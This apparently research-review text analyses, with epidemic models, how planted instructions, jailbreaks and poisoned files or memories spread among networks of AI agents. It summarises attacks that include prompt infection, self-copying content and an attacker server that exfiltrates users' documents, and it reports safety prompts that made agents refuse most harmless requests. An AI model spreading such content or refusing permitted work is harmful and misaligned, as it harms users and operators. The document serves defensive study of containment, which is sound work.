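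The projection assumes uniform mixing at both cleaning rates, so it can't be used to compare a partition that removes contacts with one that redirects them. If agents still make five contacts per cycle, all within their own group, they are as far from the contact limit as before. At 5% cleaning, 95–97% of the agents in any group where the infection takes hold would still end up infected. The test agents also shared no files, so the projection leaves out reinfection from stored content.

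### Fitting models to observed spread

Another approach is to record an outbreak among agents and look for model parameters that reproduce its curve. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave one of five agents a random, harmless codeword and counted an agent as infected once its output contained the word. They ran 20 five-round trials for each of four layouts.

In their model, each infected agent that another agent reads gets one chance per round to infect it, with probability β. An infected agent recovers with probability δ. Xie and colleagues chose the values of β and δ that best matched the average curve for each layout:

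| Layout | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Share of agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub connected to four others | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The mean squared error was between 0.0008 and 0.0045, so the model was typically off by 3 to 7 percentage points from the observed share. These fits are close, but each adjusted two parameters to match only four data points. On logs from simulated attacks with harmful content and real tasks, the mean squared error averaged 0.029, a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

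A fit like this is useful for planning a partition only if β stays the same when the layout changes, but here it ranged from 0.37 to 0.92. An operator who estimated β when all agents could read each other, then used it for a chain, would have predicted far too little spread. Agents may pay less attention to each message when they read more of them, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

Xie and colleagues also propose a warning sign, βρ(A)/δ, where A is the table of who reads whom and ρ(A) is its spectral radius. A value above 1 means that a small error should grow at first. For a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because nothing returns to an agent that has passed it on. The warning sign is therefore zero no matter how readily agents adopt what they read. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain.

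Wu and colleagues' formula for expected size handles this case better. If each agent in a chain of five infects the next with probability 0.96, the expected total is 1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + 0.96³ + 0.96⁴ = 4.6 agents, or 92% of the chain, even though R0 is zero. A low R0 therefore doesn't rule out a failure spreading to most of the agents in a short pipeline where each one reliably passes its work to the next.

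*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted models to the spread of alarm among simulated people in an evacuation shelter. The typical error was 7.6 percentage points for a model in which agents become susceptible again after recovering, and 12.8 for one in which recovery brings immunity. This supports *AgentWorm*'s choice of a model without immunity, although neither model reproduced both phases of the observed curve with one set of parameters. Letting agents respond more strongly to several alarmed neighbours did not improve the fit, so alarm looked more like a simple contagion than a complex one.

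Some simulations use epidemic equations without fitting them to data. The main recovery model in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) sets an infected agent's per-step chance of infecting each neighbour at 0.45 and of recovering at 0.1. The agent then has about an 89% chance of infecting any given neighbour before it recovers. Wide spread through a well-connected network follows almost directly from those settings, so it is not evidence about how easily language models adopt extremist views.

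### Whether more links mean more contact

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) model two rules for allocating communication among agents. Under the first, every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, so cutting a link removes contact. R0 is then proportional to the spectral radius of the network, and cutting links can lower it. Under the second, each sender divides a fixed total among its recipients, so cutting a link redirects contact to the remaining recipients. If all agents are equally susceptible and each has someone to send to, R0 is then that total multiplied by the adoption probability, whatever the layout, even if the network is split into sealed groups.

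They simulated both rules in networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak as large if it infected at least seven. With fixed exposure per link and an adoption probability of one third, increasing the number of links per agent from 16 to 30 raised R0 from 0.64 to 1.2 and the chance of a large outbreak from 5% to 20%. With a fixed total exposure per sender and an adoption probability of two thirds, R0 was 1.2 however many links each agent had, but the chance of a large outbreak still varied between 16% and 28%.

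Niu and colleagues also gave a false answer to one of six copies of the model grok-4.3, then tested all six on fictional questions. The false answer spread directly to an average of 0.67 other agents when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. In every layout, a third of the agents that received it adopted it, so it spread further only because it reached more agents. In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the share of other agents infected rose from 20% with two links to 33% with four, and was also 33% with five.

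The experiment's design largely determined that one-third share in advance. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and the false report was rated 80% reliable. The model always followed the source with the higher rating, and two of the six private sources were rated below 80%. The result therefore confirms that more links expose more agents when exposure per link is fixed, but it doesn't measure how easily grok-4.3 picks up false claims in ordinary work.

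Cutting links can also make agents less accurate, because they can correct one another's errors by comparing answers. Niu and colleagues calculate that an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time if each agent is right 65% of the time, makes its errors independently and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. With fixed exposure per link and an adoption probability of two thirds, 16 links give an R0 of 1.28, so no layout can reach 90% accuracy and keep R0 below 1. Agents that share a model tend to make the same errors, so extra neighbours would probably improve their accuracy less than this, and cutting links might reduce it less.

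### Loops between groups

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an invented example of two classes of agents, one networked and one more isolated, that are each safe alone but not together. An infected networked agent infects an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. An infected isolated agent infects an average of 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. R0 for both classes together is 1.09.

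When both within-class values are below 1, contact between the classes pushes R0 above 1 exactly when

K12 × K21 > (1 − K11)(1 − K22).

Here the left side is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.14. Matsuoka then combines message isolation, quarantined imports, protected storage and faster removal of infected agents, and assumes values that lower R0 to 0.38. Because these controls also reduce infections within each class, the example doesn't show the effect of isolation alone. Removing only the contacts between classes would lower R0 to 0.75. If every infected agent caused as many cases as before but all in its own class, R0 would rise to 1.15.

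### Shared memory as a carrier

Wu and colleagues' formula counts the handoffs that a session makes before it recovers. A contaminated note in a memory store can keep infecting the agents that read it after the session has recovered, so the note needs its own row and column in K.

Epidemiologists already model the carrier separately for waterborne disease. In a cholera example, *Petri nets in epidemiology* adds a compartment for contaminated water to the usual ones for people. Infected people contaminate the water, and others catch the disease from them or from drinking the water. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) uses a similar structure for AI, with one layer for data collections and another for models, but its contamination spreads through training rather than between agents at work.

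As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two groups of agents, A and B, exchange no messages. Each infected agent infects 0.8 others in its own group and contaminates 0.3 entries in a memory store. Each contaminated entry infects 0.5 agents in every group that reads it. If both groups use the same store, K is:

| | One infected agent in A | One infected agent in B | One contaminated entry |
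|---|---|---|---|
| New cases in A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New cases in B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| New contaminated entries | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The spectral radius is 1.08, so an outbreak can grow even though the groups never exchange messages. Giving each group a private store instead lowers the spectral radius to 0.96, and outbreaks die out.

We can check this by counting only infected agents. With private stores, an infected agent infects 0.8 others directly and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 through its store, a total of 0.95. With a shared store, it infects 0.15 through the store in each of the two groups, which raises the total to 1.10. These totals differ slightly from the spectral radii because K counts infection through the store as two steps, but both methods always agree on whether the infection can grow.

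With private stores, an outbreak that starts with one infected agent in a large group is expected to include 20 agents and 6 contaminated entries. That is a lot of cases for a system below the threshold, and small changes could push it over. For example, if entries stay in the store twice as long and infect twice as many readers, the spectral radius is 1.08 even with private stores. Deleting contaminated entries sooner can matter as much as separating the stores.

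Sharing the store raises the spectral radius here because it gives each entry more readers. If an entry infected only 0.5 agents in total, split equally between the groups, the spectral radius would stay at 0.96 and the expected number of cases would stay the same, but some of the cases would be in the other group. Sharing a store can therefore either add contacts or redirect them. To distinguish the two, an operator can check the logs to see whether entries in a shared store get more readers than entries in a private one.

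Contamination can also spread between private stores. *Conditions for transient epidemics of waterborne disease in spatially explicit systems* models communities that each have their own water reservoir, with rivers and travellers carrying the pathogen between them. For agents, the equivalent of a river might be a program that synchronises two memory stores. In the illustration, suppose each contaminated entry produces an average of s copies in the other group's store, and the copies are as infectious as the original. By Matsuoka's rule, with agents and entries as the two classes, the outbreak can grow when 0.5 × 0.3 exceeds (1 − 0.8)(1 − s), that is, when s is above 0.25.

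An average of 0.5 infections per entry can also hide large differences between entries. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured spread through shared files and found that a few agents caused most of the infections, and that the largest spreaders each infected others mainly through a single file. If most entries infect no agents and a few infect dozens, many outbreaks will die out early even when the spectral radius is above 1, but one widely read entry can start a large outbreak.

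## Experiments that change which agents can message each other

Epidemic models of AI agents mostly assume how often agents meet. Experimenters can control this contact by choosing which agents may message each other, then count how many adopt a planted instruction, answer or habit.

This kind of research goes back to 2024. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes two early demonstrations. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues spread a jailbreak among agents that could read images and remember what they had seen. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari showed that an agent could copy a malicious instruction to the agents connected to it. *NetSafe*, published the same year by Yu and colleagues, compared network layouts and found that they affected how vulnerable the agents were.

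*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) lists some of the work that followed. *G-Safeguard* (2025) detects attacks in the pattern of messages and changes the links between agents in response. *MASTER* (2025) varies the agents' roles as well as the layout, and *Architecture Matters* (2026) also varies their memory. Niu and colleagues describe a study by Shen and colleagues that planted right and wrong answers in teams with different layouts. Moderately sparse layouts suppressed the errors but still passed on useful information.

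### Six coding agents and one intermediary

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two messaging layouts for their six-agent coding team. The agents worked for 30 turns, and one started with instructions to spread an ideology, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy. In the fully connected layout, this agent could message all five others. In the second layout, it could message only one agent, which could message the remaining four. At the end, a language model graded each agent's memory file, and an agent counted as infected only if its file clearly argued for the ideology.

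Adoption was low in the second layout because the message usually failed at the second hop, from the intermediary to the agents beyond it, though it got through in some trials. In the fully connected team, much of the spread came directly from the first agent.

A rough calculation of what the layout alone might do assumes that each exposure infects with probability p and ignores any later spread. The first agent infects an average of 5p others in the fully connected team and p + 4p² when it has to go through an intermediary. If p is 0.5, the average falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If p is 0.2, it falls from 1 to 0.36. An intermediary therefore reduces spread by a larger proportion when agents are less likely to adopt the content.

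Some of the measured drop may also come from how the researchers chose their messages. They selected messages for how well they spread in the fully connected layout, and messages selected for surviving two hops might have done better. In their chain experiment, they selected for two hops, and some of those messages kept spreading for up to ten hops.

Agents in the chain met in pairs, and each agent had its own files. When the message asked for an action, the first agent infected its partner in 61% of attempts. Later agents infected their partners in 55% of attempts if they had stored the message in the file that the harness adds to their system prompt. If they had stored it elsewhere, the rate was 17%, mostly because they failed to pass it on. At 55%, an infection can keep growing if each infected agent meets at least two others.

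In the chain experiment, a short warning in the system prompt also made agents almost completely immune. The immunity held even when the researchers tried to find messages that would get past the warning, and many of the warned agents persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its own instructions.

The warning brought adoption close to zero, while the intermediary only lowered it. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different messages and had agents meet in different ways. But the warning's larger effect makes sense, because a warning lowers p, while an intermediary adds a step without changing p. Warning only the intermediary could protect all four agents behind it, provided that messages are the only way to reach them.

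The agents in the coding team also shared a workspace, so the experiment tested a bottleneck in messaging rather than a separation of groups. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that in current teams of this kind, an attacker who compromises one agent already has access to the machine all the agents use.

Choosing a resistant model as the intermediary may not be reliable, because resistance in one experiment may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4 did not adopt the AI-supremacy message in the coding team, but in the chain it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked for an action.

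### Where the first infected agent sits

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes attacks on teams of six agents, repeated with six model families. After ten rounds, the attack succeeded in 65% of cases when the attacker was at the centre of a star, 33% when all agents were connected to each other, and 24% when the attacker was at one of the star's tips.

The attacker could message five agents both from the centre of the star and in the fully connected team, but its success rate was twice as high in the star. This is probably because each target in the fully connected team also heard from four honest agents, while each target in the star heard only from the attacker. Closing links between honest agents could therefore make an attack more effective if an infected coordinator stays connected to all of them.

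Central agents also spread errors further when nobody is attacking. In the 2026 paper *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, agents running Gemini-3.5-Flash formed their own network and then communicated for five rounds. Hallucinations that started with central agents spread faster and reached a larger share of the network, while those that started at the edge often stayed there.

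In *Contagion Networks*, three DeepSeek agents judged one another's answers. An evaluator's preference grew stronger over 20 rounds when all three were connected but faded quickly along a chain.

### Agreement and committed minorities

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated far larger populations, of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Their agents play a naming game in which two agents meet and each chooses one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings.

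Because calling a language model for every choice would have cost too much, the researchers used tables of response probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four older models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. They tested eleven pairs of words in four layouts: a fully connected population, a network with a few highly connected hubs, one in which agents had nearly the same number of links, and one in which every agent had exactly four links.

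Agents mostly took longer to agree in sparse networks. With QwQ-32B, agents with four links each took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as fully connected agents, depending on the words. With 16 links they never took more than 1.8 times as long, and with 256 links the difference almost disappeared. An operator who reduces each agent's contacts from thousands to 16 would therefore gain little time. GPT-4o and Phi-4 followed the same pattern, but Llama was often no slower in sparse networks and sometimes faster.

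The pattern of connections could also change whether agents agreed and what they agreed on. With GPT-4o, fully connected agents nearly always settled on "she" rather than "he", but agents with four links usually settled on "he". With Llama, fully connected populations never agreed on "young" or "old", while agents with four fixed partners always did. This agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the partners before every meeting, so it depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly.

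Passaro and colleagues then tested how easily a minority could overturn an established word. They started with 10,000 agents that agreed on one word and replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the other. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that changes the population's choice in at least half of the runs. These are the medians over all models and word pairs:

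| Position of committed agents | Network with hubs | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The difference between positions nearly disappears if we count contacts instead of agents. In the network with hubs, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they take part in about 16% of all contacts. The least-connected 35% have four or five links each and also take part in about 16%. Committed agents therefore seem to need roughly the same share of contacts whatever their position in the network. For an operator, an agent or faction's share of messages sent is probably a better warning sign than its share of the population.

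This process is a complex contagion rather than a simple one. An agent that meets one committed agent still remembers four meetings in which its partner used the old word, so it will usually keep using that word, which encourages others to keep it too. An agent adopts the new word only if enough of its recent partners have used it, much like the beliefs in the experiments of Banerjee and Moghaddas. Whether the new word takes over therefore depends on the critical share of committed agents rather than on R0.

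Some conventions are so weak that the distinction hardly matters. When a population of Llama agents had started with the word that the model did not favour, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the convention in six of nine word pairs.

In most populations, the convention was also easier to overturn in a sparse network than in a fully connected one. Randomly placed agents using Phi-4 had to make up 29% of a fully connected population to displace the word that the model favoured, but only 13% of a population with four links per agent. For GPT-4o, the shares were 17% and 12%. Llama was again the exception, at 24% and 31%. A sparse network can therefore make a convention slower to form but easier to replace.

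### Capturing a small group

In a small group, a critical share amounts to only a few agents. Suppose an operator divides 10,000 agents that behave like GPT-4o into 1,000 sealed groups of ten, and the critical share of 17% for fully connected agents applies inside each group. Two committed agents are then enough to capture a group.

If 5% of all agents are committed and their positions are random, about 9% of the groups contain at least two of them, so the minority captures about 86 groups. In the undivided population, the same minority would be far below the critical share and capture nothing. If 20% of agents are committed, the undivided population changes its convention completely, but 38% of the small groups keep theirs. Dividing the population therefore limits the damage from a large minority but means a small one can capture some groups.

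Larger groups avoid much of the problem. If 5% of all agents are committed, a group of 100 would almost never contain the 17 committed agents needed to capture it.

An attacker who chooses where to place committed agents needs only two to capture a particular group of ten. Capturing the whole population would take about 1,700 if it were undivided and 2,000 if it were split into these small groups. Small groups therefore make a single target easier to capture, but not the whole population. By contrast, when an infection starts from a few seeds, smaller groups reduce the damage.

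These figures are extrapolated, because Passaro and colleagues tested no sealed groups and no population smaller than 1,000. Chance plays a larger role among ten agents, and earlier work they cite found that the strength of a model's bias depends on population size, in ways that differ between models.

### Two communities joined by a bridge

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested a layout closer to a partition. Ten copies of the model qwen2.5:7b played six economic games for 20 rounds each. The agents could not send messages, but a link let one agent see another's past actions. Every agent also received an anonymous summary of how the group had done in the previous round.

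The first test varied the number of links from none to 90, at which every agent could see every other. In three games, the choices that attracted individual agents were broadly good for the group, and more links tended to help or make no difference. In the other three, agents could gain by leaving the work to others or by crowding into the same place, and more links tended to lower the group's total payoff. In a game where agents contributed to a common fund, the group did best with no links.

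The second test kept the number of links at 40 and changed their arrangement. One layout had a hub, one gave every agent the same number of links, one mixed the agents well, and one divided them into two communities joined by a bridge. The arrangement hardly mattered in the first three games. In the other three, the layout with two communities did worst.

Ilami and Heydari found that removing links between agents limited the spread of selfish strategies. Concentrating the same number of links within communities, which resembles redirecting contacts, helped those strategies become established. Karlin's theorem also predicts harm from redirected contacts, but only when the groups differ. The agents in these experiments were identical, so the harm more likely came from agents reinforcing each other's behaviour within a community.

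The result is a reason for caution about partial separation, but it doesn't show what complete separation would do, because the bridge stayed open. Ilami and Heydari also measured payoffs rather than infections, and they used one small model with 12 runs for each game and layout.

### Cutting off agents after an attack begins

Operators can also wait to separate agents until something looks wrong. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on normal conversations between agents. It scores how much each agent's reply differs from the others', and a program then removes the links of the three agents with the highest scores. Nothing replaces those links, so this is strictly a removal of contacts.

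In every test, an attacker controlled exactly three agents. With GPT-4o-mini answering common-sense questions, the attacks had these success rates after three rounds:

| Layout | Prompt attack, no defence | Prompt attack, agents cut off | Memory attack, no defence | Memory attack, agents cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42% | 24% | 27% | 7% |
| Tree | 33% | 24% | 21% | 8% |
| Star | 50% | 22% | 27% | 9% |
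| Random | 42% | 30% | 24% | 9% |

Cutting off agents helped in every layout. Against prompt attacks, it helped most in the star, where those attacks had succeeded most often. Miao and colleagues also tested G-Safeguard, which uses a detector trained on labelled examples of attacks. The detector identified the compromised agents almost perfectly, and prompt attacks then succeeded about 19% of the time in all four layouts. Layout had mattered mainly because it determined which agents the compromised ones could reach. The remaining 19% may include ordinary mistakes as well as the influence compromised agents had before they were cut off.

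BlindGuard also worked in larger teams. In a memory attack on 20 agents without a defence, the attack's success rate rose from 16% after the first round to 30% after the third. With BlindGuard, it rose from 4% to 6%. With 50 agents, the success rate after three rounds was 21% without a defence and 4% with BlindGuard.

A weaker model made containment much harder. With Qwen3-8B in the random layout, the success rate of prompt attacks rose over three rounds from 41% to 75% without a defence, from 29% to 46% with BlindGuard, and only from 19% to 21% with G-Safeguard. BlindGuard slowed the attack but didn't stop it, probably because its detector left some compromised agents connected.

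The detector had an advantage because it was given the number of agents to remove. It always removed three, so for each compromised agent it missed, it cut off a clean one. Miao and colleagues therefore tried a version that removed every agent scoring above a fixed threshold. This version performed about as well against prompt attacks in three of the four layouts and worse in the star. The success rate of memory attacks rose from about 9% to 15% or 16% in the star and random layouts.

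Blocking messages between agents limits the spread of failures less than blocking every route a failure can spread through. Matsuoka reports that sandboxing the agents broke the infection loop in *AgentWorm*. The loop needed both messages and a configuration that agents could rewrite.

### The cost to cooperation

Defences that make agents suspicious can also make them less useful. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They gave one agent a harmful instruction that could spread to the others, and counted how often the simulation ended in an explosion. They ran it 36 times for each defence and each of five OpenAI models.

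Two of the defences were safety instructions. A "passive" instruction told agents to watch for attempts to misuse them, and an "active" one also told them to alert others. The other two defences, which the researchers called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a harmful request safely. In a separate test of 5,400 trials, agents received requests that were unusual but harmless:

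| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

On average, the safety instructions prevented about as many explosions as the active vaccine but made agents refuse many more harmless requests. The drawbacks were larger for some models. With the active instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions, but it accepted only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. Both kinds of instruction increased the number of explosions for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

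An operator who wants to use a warning like the one Papadopoulos and colleagues tested should therefore also measure how it affects ordinary work. The vaccine results show that a loss of cooperation is avoidable in at least one setting, although accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation.

Peigné and colleagues did not vary which agents could message each other, so their figures do not measure how much useful work a partition would prevent. A partition keeps useful requests from reaching an agent, which is a different problem from a suspicious agent that may refuse the requests it receives. Measuring the work lost to a partition requires counting finished tasks.

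### How far secrets travel

Information can cross a boundary without infecting any agent. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) gave agents private information in 485 business scenarios and ran each scenario in six layouts. The smallest layout had only the scenario's two original agents, and the others added agents that had no permission to know the secret. The main tests used the model Qwen3-32B.

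The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure hardly changed with the layout, staying between 61% and 63%. What changed was who received the secret. When nobody was trying to extract it, it reached an added agent in these shares of scenarios:

| Layout | Secret reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Two original agents | 0%, because there were no added agents |
| Seven agents, one coordinator | 35% |
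| Four agents, all connected | 46% |
| Seven agents, all connected | 44% |
| Ten agents, all connected | 45% |
| Seven agents, two-level hierarchy | 50% |

Neither the number of agents nor the number of links predicts these results. Increasing a fully connected team from four agents to ten made almost no difference. Seven agents need six links whether they are arranged around a single coordinator or in a two-level hierarchy, but the secret travelled further in the hierarchy. An audit that only counts open channels could therefore rank these layouts wrongly.

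The software framework connecting the agents mattered even more. In a separate comparison that kept the layout fixed, leakage differed by a factor of about 150 between frameworks, so a leak rate measured in one framework may be useless for planning a partition in another.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested a filter that checks whether a message's recipient is allowed to know the information in it. The filter lowered the share of unauthorised disclosures that got through from 97% to 29%, but still let through 94% of permitted ones. Redacting every detected secret gave almost the same protection but let through only 21% of permitted disclosures. For secrets, filtering a link can therefore preserve many of the permitted disclosures that closing it would block. Harmful instructions are harder to filter this way because there may be no list of who is allowed to read them.

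### How to test fully separate groups

Few experiments have tested completely separate groups. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) is typical in
 that it arranged five agents in a star, a chain, a cycle, a mesh or a fully connected network, and every agent in each layout had some connection to the rest of the team. Ilami and Heydari's test with no links comes closer, but it isolated individual agents rather than groups, and the agents still shared a summary of the results.

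If one seed starts in a sealed group, a transmitted failure cannot reach the other groups by definition, so an experiment that confirmed this would add little. The open questions are whether the seal holds during real work, whether agents replace their lost contacts, and how much work they still finish. A direct test could give 24 agents the same project under several arrangements:

- One undivided team.
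- Four groups of six, with a limit on messages so that agents cannot replace lost contacts.
- Four groups of six without that limit.
- Four groups of six with one permitted link between each pair of groups.

Each group would need its own files, memory and tools. Half of the runs in each arrangement should have no seed. Failures in those runs would show how often agents fail for a common reason or start an outbreak by themselves. The researchers could then repeat the test with groups sorted by model, since theory predicts that redirected contacts can raise R0 when groups are sorted this way.

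The measurements should include new infections per infected agent, the final number of infected agents, the time to each infection and the number of finished tasks. Message logs would show what share of lost contacts the agents replaced. Without that information, a partition that failed because agents messaged each other more often within their groups could look like evidence against separation.

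Such a test needs many runs because the 24 agents in a run infect each other, so each run counts as one independent result, not 24. Suppose large outbreaks occur in 60% of seeded runs with an undivided team and 30% with a partitioned one. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 42 seeded runs per arrangement.

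## Experiments in which separate agents share files or memory

Even if agents cannot message each other, a failure can spread through shared files and stored memories. *Share-Borne AI Virus* is the closest existing test of how far failures can spread this way. Its assistants have private memories and are connected only by the files their users exchange, so an operator might well consider them already separate.

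### Assistants connected only by files

The researchers built 36 test settings in which groups of people worked together or organised their private lives, from customer support to social gatherings. Each setting lasted 10–20 time steps and had 3–12 people, all with their own assistant. A fixed schedule determined who asked their assistant to read, write or edit which file. On average, an assistant received 1.2 files from others in the quietest settings and 4.6 in the busiest.

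Each run began with one poisoned file in one assistant's workspace. The harmful content ranged from a false preference for a soft drink to an order to keep running an attacker's software. An assistant counted as infected if its memory kept this content. The researchers ran every setting twice with each of four models. They then ran each model once in three larger settings, which had 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three poisoned files:

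| Model | Share infected, 3–12 assistants | Share infected, 30 assistants | Early R, 30 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

The longest chain in the larger settings passed through eight assistants. Early R is the average number of others infected by each assistant that caught the infection in the first 15 steps, when most were still uninfected. These averages come from only 19–30 assistants per model, and the one for Kimi-K2.6 would fall to about 1.4 without a single assistant that infected 19 others.

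The number of infected assistants grew steadily, by about one every two steps, because people exchanged files at a limited rate. The median time between an assistant's infection and an infection it caused was ten steps. A step has no fixed length, so these figures can't be converted to hours or days.

Every assistant in a run used the same model, and the researchers had optimised the harmful content separately for each model, so the results don't show how far the same content would spread in a group that mixed models. Finding content that spread took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Content that would weaken security or leak data spread less than the mostly harmless content in the main test, reaching 27% of GPT-5.6 Luna assistants in the small settings, compared with 38%.

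### Meeting an infected file and adopting its content

A clean assistant becomes infected when it reads an infected file and adopts its content. The researchers measured these two steps separately in the small settings. Depending on the model, 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. When an assistant read an infected file, it adopted the content in 69% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% with Kimi-K2.6, 94% with GPT-OSS-120B and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

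A partition changes how often assistants encounter infected files but not how readily they adopt the content. All four models followed the same schedules, so the differences in the share of infected files, from 18% to 55%, reflect how many files the assistants had contaminated rather than how many they exchanged. That share therefore can't be read as a contact rate. Infected assistants running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro put the harmful content into 83–86% of the files they wrote, about twice the share for the other two models. An operator who finds few infected files after a partition can't assume that the partition is the reason.

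At this adoption rate, an assistant that keeps reading infected files will probably become infected. If each infected file independently had a 69% chance of infecting its reader, 97% of assistants that read three would be infected. Real assistants varied more than this, and one running GPT-5.6 Luna read six infected versions of files without adopting the content. Of the 42 assistants that escaped infection in the larger settings, 25 had read no file known to be infected. Of the 17 that had read at least one, 15 ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

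The researchers also compared spread in the small settings with features of the sharing network, such as its size, density and the number of people each person exchanged files with. None of these predicted the share of infected assistants, with correlations between −0.05 and +0.07 across all models. About half of all pairs of people could exchange files, and in every setting a chain of files led from the seed to every assistant. None of the networks was partitioned, so these correlations don't test the effect of a partition.

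The larger settings had overlapping social circles but no separate groups either. If an operator had divided the 30 assistants into three equal, sealed groups, three seeds given to different assistants at random would have reached an average of 72% of the groups. The researchers deliberately placed their seeds far apart, so those seeds would probably have reached more. In 10 of the 12 runs, most infections came from only one of the three seeds. The other two might have caused more infections in sealed groups, where they would not have competed with it for uninfected assistants.

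### A few assistants and files cause most infections

In the larger settings, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of all transmissions. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run. With GPT-5.6 Luna, however, no assistant infected more than three others.

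Uneven transmission makes early extinction more likely. The average early R across all models was 1.66. If the number of new cases per assistant varied only by chance, a chain from one infected assistant would die out about 33% of the time. With the measured unevenness (a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion of 0.79), this rises to about 64%. All 12 runs produced outbreaks, but each started with three seeds, and the researchers had chosen settings in which outbreaks would not easily die out.

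For an operator with many small groups, this means that most infections that cross into a new group may spread no further, while one file with readers in many groups could start outbreaks in several. Targeted screening is also attractive, because blocking all transmission from the top 20% of spreaders would have lowered R from 1.66 to about 0.5. An operator can identify the top spreaders only afterwards, but the number of people who read an assistant's files would be a reasonable guide beforehand.

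The most damaging file appeared in a run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An infected assistant wrote it at step 5, and over the next 41 steps the file infected 14 assistants directly. Including the infections that spread from those 14, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Infected files usually caused infections sooner, a median of three steps after they were written.

### Resetting assistants but leaving the files

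Infected files can restart an outbreak that seems to be over. In one run, the infection from one seed stopped spreading for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants. In another, the first assistant to read a poisoned file resisted it, but three others read it later and adopted its content. Those three and the assistants infected through them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections.

Resetting assistants would not have removed any of these files. The researchers did not test resets, but a reset assistant is as susceptible as before, and in the small settings most clean assistants that read an infected file adopted its content. An operator therefore needs to quarantine infected files before wiping memories, or at the same time. Waiting for new cases to stop is not enough. In the run with the 23-step pause, an operator who declared the outbreak over after 20 steps without a new case (twice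 the median time between linked infections) would have been wrong.

Partitioning agents during an outbreak stops new files from crossing between groups, but infected files that have already crossed can keep infecting agents in the receiving group.

### Blocking the outside server

The main results depend on a server that the attacker runs outside the settings. Infected assistants sent this server the files they wrote, and the server returned them with a complete copy of the harmful content, so the content did not degrade from one assistant to the next. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent at least one file, so the attacker also obtained their users' documents.

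Blocking access to unapproved outside addresses would cut the assistants off from the server, stopping both the leak and the restoration of the content, but assistants could still copy the content themselves. The researchers tested that case with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running 30 of the settings twice each. The infection reached 21% of assistants overall. It reached at least one assistant in 38% of runs, a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%.

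These figures count an assistant as infected only if its memory also keeps the instruction to pass the content on. By this stricter definition, the infection reached 71% of assistants in the main test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The difference between 71% and 21% doesn't isolate the effect of blocking the server, because the models differed and the researchers searched less extensively for content that spread without the server. The server is used only after an infected assistant writes a new file, so its absence doesn't directly explain why 62% of runs had no infections.

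The files that infected assistants wrote are better evidence of the server's effect. Without the server, assistants that held the harmful content left it out of 32% of their files at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, though few files remained by then. A chain that had started still had an estimated 73% chance of continuing to the next hop. The figure for GPT-5.6 Luna with the server was similar, at 71%, although it uses the looser definition. Blocking outside access therefore looks worthwhile but doesn't replace controls on the files.

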